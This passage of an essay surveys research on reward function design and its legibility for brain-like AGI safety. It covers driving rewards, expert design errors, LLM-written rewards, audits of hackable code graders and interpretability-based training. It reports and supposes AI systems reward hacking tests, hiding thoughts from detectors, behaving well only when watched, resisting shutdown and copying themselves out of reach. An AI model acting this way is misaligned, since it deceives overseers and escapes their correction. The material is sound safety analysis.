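| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
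| Does the paper omit part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

A bad result on any of the last four checks is only a warning. The second and third checks cover nine of the ten papers because collisions seemed impossible in the tenth.

A penalty for changing lanes is an example of the first problem. Smooth driving usually involves few lane changes, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

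The third check asks how often a car could crash before its reward fell to that of a parked car. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

and G is the total reward for a trip. The most cautious of the nine functions gives −120 for staying parked, about −31 for arriving and about −2,342 for crashing, so p is 0.96. That is 25 successful trips for each crash, and since the routes are only 40 metres long, it comes to one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash about 2,000 times less often. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less, but the other eight were for ordinary driving.

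### Thirty experts and four numbers

The driving papers don't show whether their designers misread the rewards or didn't care about crashes in a simulator. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a very small task, and compared what they wrote with what the task required.

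In the task, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gets hungry again as soon as it stops eating, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. A participant had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

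Giving 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent. Fifty-three percent submitted a function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the strategy that earned the most reward was not the best one for avoiding hunger. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

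One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. These were the numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent becomes thirsty just after its first mouthful. It earns 0.3 for each step to the food, 1 for the mouthful, and −1 for each step back, for a total of about −5. If it had stayed at the water for those 19 steps, it would have earned nearly 6. The best strategy under these numbers is to stay at the water and keep drinking forever.

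Anyone can read off the reward this function gives in each situation, so it is fully legible in the sense used here. The participant missed how the rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts judged situations one by one, and only 30% mentioned accumulated reward. This is a separate difficulty for anyone hoping to control an AI with readable reward code, because a person can understand every line and still be wrong about what an agent will do to maximise the total.

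How well a reward function works also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 over training with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031 with it. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then changed how heavily the agents discounted later rewards and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

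The participants were mostly students, and they had an hour. More experienced engineers might have done better, although the task was also far simpler than their usual work.

### When language models write the reward

Engineers can now have a language model write reward code. The model writes several reward functions from a description of the task, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically work much better than human-written ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such methods.

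In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed automatic checks before training. The agent trained on the best one pressed the button 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never did. The worst function may still have described the task correctly, since an agent can fail to learn from a correct reward.

The same researchers found flaws in the hand-written rewards in standard tests of walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The team then programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot, and these scored about as well. In another test, a simulated care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with over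 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Watching the agents was not a reliable check either. The raters' judgments of whether an agent had completed its task correlated well with the official scores for robot arms (0.78) but poorly for humanoid robots (0.26), partly because speed and force are hard to judge from a video. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the study.

### Graders for language models

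To train language models to program, developers give them bugs to fix and reward any change that passes a set of tests. This rule fits on one line, but it has the same weakness as Byrnes's penalty for lying, which applies only when the liar is caught. The model gets the reward if its code passes the tests, even if the bug is still there.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs, and had a language model try to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing fix alongside the correct one to compare their behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the fixes, 22.4% of the tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the correct fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8% did. The tests were the same, so a grader that passes an audit by one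 model may fail an audit by a more capable one.

These rates overstate the problem somewhat, because the attacker saw part of the correct fix and some differences may be harmless. When Rajan counted only differences on cases the bug report described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

Flawed graders have also affected real training data. Rajan checked 873 fixes that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding agent. A language model that reviewed the results judged 6.9% of the fixes wrong. The rates in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%, though no human reviewed any of the model's verdicts.

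Language models were unreliable at judging the graders without running them. Rajan used one model to write new tests meant to block the bad fixes, and another to judge whether the tests would work. Of the new tests that ran properly, 62% rejected the correct fix. Rajan could run the code to check 61 of the judge's predictions that a test would block a bad fix, and 30 of them were wrong. The first version of his paper relied on the judge and reported repairs to nine of eleven tasks. When he ran the tests, only one of the seven hackable tasks that the judge had passed was repaired.

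A much smaller experiment shows how training makes such errors worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to some rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. During training, the model's reward went up while its share of correct answers went down.

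In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) tested written instructions instead of code. Models exploited flaws in the instructions in 50–70% of cases. This rate fell by over 90% when each model criticised its first answer and then rewrote the instructions. Models can therefore repair some flaws in text, even though Rajan's judge did badly with tests.

### Knowing every transistor

All of these engineers had the source code, but a neuroscientist has to work out the brain's reward function from the hardware. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this approach on the processor from an early Atari games console, which people already understand. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers had mapped every connection well enough to simulate it exactly.

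Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as helping to add two numbers, so a researcher who saw these results might mistakenly call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of a few transistors also followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

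Some methods did better. One picked out the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Still, Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed far less about how a processor works than an engineering student knows.

They warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains. The chip has only one kind of transistor, while the hypothalamus has hundreds of types of neuron, some apparently specialised for particular needs. They also suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been doing a single simple operation. The experiments that switched on AgRP neurons and measured eating are closer to that case. But the chip shows that a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings wouldn't be enough to recover the brain's reward code.

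Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, including the rule that scores its answers. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the brain's rules for development and learning are likewise much easier to understand than the connections those rules produce, so they recommend that neuroscientists study the rules.

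This is close to the short-program claim but not wholly independent of it, since Lillicrap and Kording thank Marblestone for his help. The 100 lines don't have to define a cat, because the scoring rule compares the network's answer with a label that a person has attached to each picture. An animal has no such labels, so it still faces the symbol grounding problem.

Research on reading trained networks has grown a lot since 2019, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results and little agreement on how they fit together.

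### Finding an error and fixing it

These studies don't show that careful people are unable to audit reward code, because the driving researchers weren't preparing to put their cars on public roads and Booth's participants were trying to train an agent quickly. Errors were often easy to find once somebody looked for them. Knox and colleagues did a few sums, without training a car, and found that the CARLA reward function gives crashing a higher reward than parking.

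Their own paper contains a small example of both the problem and the remedy. For the most cautious driving reward, the appendix lists the value of a crash as −515.71. The reward formula in the same appendix gives about −2,342, the value used above, and only that value leads to the published answer of one crash per kilometre. The printed number is evidently a mistake that the authors missed, but readers can catch it by calculating the value from the formula.

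Some of the checking can be automated. Booth and colleagues had a program compute the best strategy for each participant's numbers in all 12 layouts of the grid, which exposed every invalid function. That works only for tiny worlds, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody could manually check a realistic driving reward for every behaviour it might encourage. For larger tasks, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The measure helps only if the person's stated preferences are accurate. *HERALD* (2026) treats the reward for a search agent as a program to test for loopholes before training begins.

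People can also audit what the agent does. In the digit experiment, checking a quarter of the answers that the faulty grader had accepted, and correcting the training to match, brought the model's accuracy to 95.2%. Checking all of them brought it to 97.2%. Such checks require someone who can recognise a wrong answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked for shortcuts by reading a model's outputs. The agent found some obvious ones, but in one case it gave a confident but wrong answer about when the shortcut had begun.

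In the most thorough clean-up so far, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, spent 404 hours and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found that 23 still accepted bad fixes. But 404 hours is little more than half an hour per task, and a single important reward function would presumably get much more attention. Rajan also produced a new test for each of the 23 that rejects the bad fix and accepts the correct one. He managed the same for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set. Graders for scientific tasks were harder to exploit. An AI agent had an hour to attack each of 61 tasks and never succeeded.

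Repairs like these are the best argument for readable reward code. An engineer who discovers that CARLA's reward undervalues crashes knows which number to change, whereas a large trained reward model with the same fault has no single number to correct. By the figures above, the penalty for a wreck would have to rise from 0.00002 to about 2 million before the reward required the car to drive even as safely as a drunk teenager. With a penalty that large, a car that can't yet drive well may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, so the engineer would have to plan the training as well as correct the number.

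## What a legible reward would mean for brain-like AGI

An engineer can repair CARLA's reward because the simulator measures each of its terms, such as distance or speed. Most of what people would want an AGI to care about is harder to measure. "Reward the agent when a person nearby is pleased" is a short, readable rule, but a programmer still has to decide how the program will detect that someone is pleased.

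### Three strengths of legibility

A reward function can be legible in three senses, each more demanding than the last:

1. Readable code: a competent reader can follow every line.
2. Predictable reward: the reader can also say how much reward any given situation will bring.
3. Predictable wants: the reader can also say what an agent trained on that reward will come to want.

Suppose first that people show they are pleased by pressing a green button. The rule is then

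```
if distance_to_person < 3 and green_button_pressed:
    reward = 1
```

Anyone reading this code can see that the agent earns a point only when the button is pressed with someone within three metres. But they can't tell from the code what the agent will want. If pleasing people is the only way to get the button pressed during training, an agent that wants people to be pleased will behave exactly like one that wants button presses. The two will behave differently only when they get a chance to press the button themselves or to stop someone from leaving the room.

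A button is also a poor measure, since people forget to press it. A programmer might replace it with a neural network trained on labelled pictures of pleased and displeased people:

```
if distance_to_person < 3 and pleased(camera_image) > 0.5:
    reward = 1
```

Now the reader can follow the code only as far as the word `pleased`. That word stands for a network with perhaps millions of weights, and the only practical way to learn what reward a scene will bring is to run the network on it. Testing the network helps less than it seems to. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions, and ten of them would please someone. If the network rewards nine of those ten and wrongly rewards 1% of the other 990, it is right about 99% of the time. But it rewards roughly 19 actions, and about ten of these please nobody. If one of the wrongly rewarded actions is holding up a photograph of a smiling face,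 that may well be the easiest way for the agent to earn reward.

| | Button | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Yes | Only as far as the call to `pleased` |
| Predictable reward | Yes | Only for scenes that someone has tested |
| Predictable wants | No | No, and the detector's mistakes add new things to want |

Even a perfect detector would leave the bottom row uncertain. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* explains that a reward function shapes an agent's goals, but that the goals ultimately depend on the agent's learned internal representations. Byrnes adds in *Reward Function Design* that a planning agent judges a new plan by its learned values, and that the reward can correct those values only after the agent has carried out the plan. If the plan is for the agent to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes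 too late.

A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* quotes Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, which says that if an AI's reward function is suitably designed, "its benevolence is assured". Byrnes replied that Shanahan seemed to be confusing a reward function with an agent's goals.

Training conditions matter too, but programmers control them only for a while. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes draws an analogy to childhood. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but an adult who has lived for years in a distant city tends to behave in whatever way suits life there. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI that keeps learning. If he is right, the reward function matters more in the long run than the training environment, which strengthens the case for reading it. But anyone reading it would also have to predict what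 the agent will learn from the real world.

### Which drives an AGI would need

Engineers would not have to write as much code as the brain's steering subsystem contains, because a program without a body doesn't need to control breathing, swallowing or hormones. If intelligence turns out to need a body, Byrnes says, programmers could supply a virtual one, with virtual hormones if necessary.

He sorts what could go into an AGI's steering subsystem into three categories:

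| Category | Examples | Do people have it? | Would an AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably needed for intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Kindness to friends, guilt, disgust, hunger | Yes | Only if researchers work out the circuits and developers choose to include them |
| Anything else | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | If programmers put it in |

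He puts kindness and guilt in the middle row because people who lack the usual social drives can still be highly intelligent. The sociopaths he has known understood science and other people well, and carried out elaborate plans. This is decent evidence that an individual can be intelligent without ordinary compassion. It is weaker evidence that such people could have developed language and science from nothing, since they learned both from other people.

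The top row might take very little code. A simple curiosity reward is the size of the agent's prediction error:

r = |x − x̂|

where x is what the agent observes and x̂ is what it expected. It is about as short as a reward function can be, but nobody can work out r from the situation alone. The same card trick might earn 5 points the first time and 0.1 the tenth, because the agent has learned to predict it. So the second sense of legibility fails here without any detector at all.

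Curiosity also doesn't steer an agent towards any particular subject. Byrnes imagines an agent that studies the shapes of clouds forever and ignores people, so he suggests adding a drive to attend to human language. This drive would need only a classifier that recognises speech reasonably well, which he calls trivial with today's tools. The classifier would be another trained network, so even this minimal program would call a function that nobody can read.

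Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get the top row right after a couple of tries, though he allows that it could be extremely hard. An easy top row would be bad for safety, because developers could then build a capable AGI with a very short reward function well before anyone knew how to write the part about kindness.

### Writing the reward by hand

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for whatever its owner wants. For example, Byrnes expects a typical machine learning researcher, asked to build an AI that makes money, to base the reward on the bank balance. He thinks this would work until the agent became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

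A legible reward is easy to correct, and engineers already rely on this. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, edit the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it will keep producing impressive results. But he thinks it stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while engineers were watching and try to get a copy of itself out of their reach.

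Engineers also make mistakes when they write short rewards, as Knox and colleagues found with driving. Some aims are hard to reward directly even without mistakes. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives "Don't die" as an example, presumably because an agent that has died can't learn from the penalty.

Byrnes's main objection is to what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is of this kind, including both versions of the rule about pleased people. If an agent breaks a rule in a minor, deniable way and nobody notices, it still gets its reward. It learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea, and the next violation can be larger. Adding more penalties doesn't help, because each one still depends on someone or something noticing the violation.

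One commenter on *Reward Function Design* thinks a single formula could get round all this. The idea is to make the AI very averse to risk, then pay it for good work. If w is the AI's total payment, its score is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α means more caution. With α at 1, a certain payment of 1 scores 0.63, while a 50% chance of 1,000 scores only 0.5. An AI with this attitude should prefer a small, reliable wage to a gamble on taking over the world. The commenter estimates that $1.99 could be enough for an easily checked task, where an AI indifferent to risk might demand 2% of the universe.

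The formula is readable, and anyone who knows w can calculate the score. But the scheme's safety depends on the third sense of legibility, because training has to produce an AI that is this cautious, even about gambles that weren't in its training. The commenter thinks this needs only a little more training data. There are no experiments yet, and the commenter agrees that some empirical questions need answers before anyone deploys the scheme.

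### Copying human social instincts

People's reward functions at least sometimes make them kind, even when nobody is watching, so it must be possible to write one that does. Byrnes illustrates this with a story in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a series of bargains that nobody else will ever find out about. In the first, an alien in an unreachable part of the universe gets a speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people are spared HIV. He accepts. By the tenth day, Omega is offering to vaporise a planet of happy aliens and give Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea, and he refuses.

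Thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to Byrnes, which gives him a reason to refuse that an agent with a behaviourist reward would lack. He suggests that the thought assessor for people, like the one for spiders, stops learning when no people are present but still responds to thoughts about them. He therefore would never learn from harming someone far away that absent people don't count.

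A programmer could copy this feature in a line or two, but that would not make the reward more predictable. Someone who read a list of face and voice detectors would be unlikely to guess that the reward also covers faceless aliens who communicate by gurgling.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) see two further advantages in their survey *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. First, engineers could go through the list of human drives and leave out undesirable ones, such as aggression and the pursuit of power. Second, many bodily drives weaken once satisfied. If an agent told to make paperclips had a reward that worked like thirst, it would get less reward from each extra paperclip and have less reason to turn the world into them.

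Removing drives may be harder than it sounds. Hunger, thirst and fear seem to share a switch for suppressing pain, and if social drives share parts in the same way, deleting aggression could change something else. The strength of each drive also matters. Byrnes notes that people at either extreme of almost any innate drive tend to have serious psychological problems, and he wouldn't know how to find the right settings without trial and error. Tests could mislead, because an AI that grew up among other AIs might feel compassion for them and none for people.

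Human drives also evolved for a world that has largely disappeared. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes caribou that begin their migration when the days reach a certain length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the migration no longer matches the plants' timing. The caribou's rule is readable, and it worked until the climate changed. Human drives have run into similar trouble with refined sugar and social media, and an AGI's circumstances would be even stranger. Marblestone warns in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not apply to a superintelligence.

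### Finding the circuits first

Nobody can copy these instincts yet, because nobody knows the circuits. Mineault and colleagues discuss three ways to find out what the brain rewards.

One is to work backwards from dopamine. If dopamine neurons report the prediction error δ, then in a standard model

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

so a researcher who knows δ and the brain's value estimates V can solve for the reward r. (This leaves out discounting.) Suppose δ is 0.3, the current situation is worth 2 and the next is worth 1.8. Then r is 0.5. But if the next situation is really worth 2.3 to the animal, the same dopamine signal means that r is 0. The method is only as good as the measurements of V. Real dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals change with the animal's internal state.

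Another way is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the method works only for small problems, under assumptions about rationality that probably don't hold. Byrnes doubts it would help even in principle. To use it, an AGI would have to identify which unlabelled entry in its world model stands for a human. He also suspects that algorithms compatible with the method would be much less powerful than brain-like ones.

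The remaining option is to trace the circuits themselves. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, written for the think tank IFP's collection of project ideas, Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who heads the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio, ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years. The money would pay for complete wiring diagrams of five small-mammal brains, at about $30 million each. Until recently, estimates for mapping a single mouse brain were closer to a billion dollars. Roughly $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and storage, and the rest would cover running costs.

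The choice of animals reflects the interest in drives. Besides a male and a female mouse, the plan includes a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is fiercely territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in cooperative colonies). In the first year, the project would produce a pilot image of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. By the end of the second, it would finish the male mouse, with its neurotransmitters and cell types labelled. It would concentrate on reward circuits in the third year, add the other three species in the fourth, and complete the data in the fifth.

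Comparing species seems a sensible way to narrow the search, since a circuit that voles have and mice lack is a reasonable candidate for pair bonding. But none of the five brains is human. The species also differ in many other ways, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how far chemicals like NPY spread, so researchers would still have to test candidate cells in living animals.

The maps might not be finished before superintelligent brain-like AGI arrives. In January 2026 Byrnes guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away, but said it could be sooner or later. If Congress funded the project from 2027, the maps would be complete around 2032, past the early end of his range. Marblestone expects that even with large mapping projects, the research would take more than a few years to produce results.

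### Letting a trained model compute the reward

Developers who can't write a rule for what they want can instead train a reward model on users' feedback, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (2018)* proposed. The learned reward can cover qualities that nobody knows how to define, such as helpfulness. But it is also the green-button rule with a better detector, so any errors in the detector become errors in the reward, and the reward isn't readable code from the start. Byrnes points out that a capable enough agent could force users to give good feedback, for example by kidnapping their families.

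A more unusual option is to compute the reward from the agent's own thoughts. In code, it might look like this:

```
if active(agent_thoughts, "deceiving someone"):
    reward = reward - 10
```

This penalty for lying applies whether or not anyone would have caught the lie, unlike an ordinary one. Byrnes thinks human compassion works similarly.

Many safety researchers consider it dangerous to train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the most forbidden technique. Byrnes defends a version of it in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), but quotes Yudkowsky's objection that such training partly selects for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". If a model learns to hide its thoughts from the detector, its developers can no longer use the detector to audit it.

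Byrnes agrees about language models but thinks a brain-like design could escape the worst of the problem, because it would store beliefs and desires separately. As a rough model, suppose the agent scores a plan by

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

where each b is how strongly the plan activates some concept, and each w is how much the agent likes that concept. Rewards change only the w's. The concepts themselves come from learning to predict the world, so a penalty for deception makes the agent dislike deception without directly changing how it represents deception. A language model has no such division, and the same penalty could teach it to represent deception in a way that the detector misses.

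A week after posting this, Byrnes added a correction saying that if the agent happens to hit on a kind of deception the detector doesn't recognise, the plan will earn reward and the agent will repeat it. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than the same technique in a language model, but accepts that it might not work at all. The calculations above also assume that someone can find the concept of deception among millions of unlabelled concepts.

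Others were more willing to try it on today's models. *Intentional Design*, from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside neural networks, complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and start again, without being able to steer the training as it happens. It proposes giving them a way to do so. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying such methods. It says critics worry less about the research than about AI companies adopting the results and breaking their own safety tools. It thinks this is less likely because the companies' heavily optimised training systems would be such a nuisance to change.

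### A new field, or many more drives?

Byrnes doesn't think any of these options is ready. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, he called for a field that studies what the reward should be instead of how to maximise it. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward and largely ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem. The following month he added the field to his list of recommended research programmes and gave it four stars out of five, or five for work aimed squarely at alignment.

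The field already has a few ideas about reward functions, including curiosity and inverse reinforcement learning, and Byrnes would like dozens more. When a commenter suggested using simulations to search for good reward functions, he answered that theory has to come first. A search can only find a good reward function if the set it searches contains one, and nobody knows how to describe such a set.

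Some leading researchers are less worried. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that he agrees with this prediction but strongly disagrees that making such agents obedient or kind is straightforward.

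Chen and Macosko suggest in their preprint that alignment may be hard because AI is under-specified. Today's models resemble the brain's learning subsystem and improve with size, but developers add human preferences only at the end. Evolution instead gave animals many drives that check one another. On this view, engineers shouldn't look for a short reward.

It isn't clear that the number of drives is what restrains an agent, though the idea has some appeal. Suppose an agent has ten drives, each worth at most 1 point, so its maximum score is 10. Once all ten are satisfied, it gains nothing by going further. Now add an eleventh drive that gives 0.01 points per dollar, with no limit. Beyond $1,000, money is worth more than everything else combined, and the agent should sacrifice the other ten drives if doing so earns enough money. The limits restrain the agent, and a reward with a single drive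 could have a limit too.

More drives would also make the code harder to check, since each new one can interact with all the others. Ten drives form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Chen and Macosko's evidence from cell types may show that evolution's solution is long. It doesn't show that a long reward is safer, and people still start wars despite having the full set of opposing drives.

### If AGI comes from language models

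All of this may be irrelevant if developers reach AGI with language models. These models learn most of their abilities by predicting human text, and training with rewards adjusts their behaviour only later. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from a reward based on winning and losing, they don't get their abilities from a compact reward function.

Byrnes expects the field to return to agents that learn mainly from reward. He points out that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and about $5 billion. Commenters objected that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads, signs and cars to suit human drivers, and that new drivers already have years of everyday experience. Language models have also improved a great deal since he made the argument.

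But the two kinds of AI may become more alike. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to make language models better at long tasks, and Byrnes says his argument about behaviourist rewards would apply equally to a language model that got most of its competence that way. The rewards are very different from a thousand lines of Python. One commenter notes that they can come from another language model, which judges how well each answer fits a long document of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

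A document like that is easier to read than any code, so it does well on the first sense of legibility. But the reward for a particular answer depends on how the judging model interprets the document, which the reader can learn only by running the model. In this respect, "Be considerate of the person you are talking to" is equivalent to a call to `pleased`.

Another possibility is to make what the model learns readable, instead of its reward. A commenter on Byrnes's defence of reading an agent's thoughts describes an experiment in which an automated process improved a language model's written instructions without changing its weights. Afterwards, people could read the instructions to see what the process had taught the model, and delete anything they didn't like. This brings people much closer to predicting what the model will want than reading a reward function does. It works only while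 the instructions stay in plain English that people understand as well as the model does, and the commenter doubts that this would hold for a sufficiently capable model.
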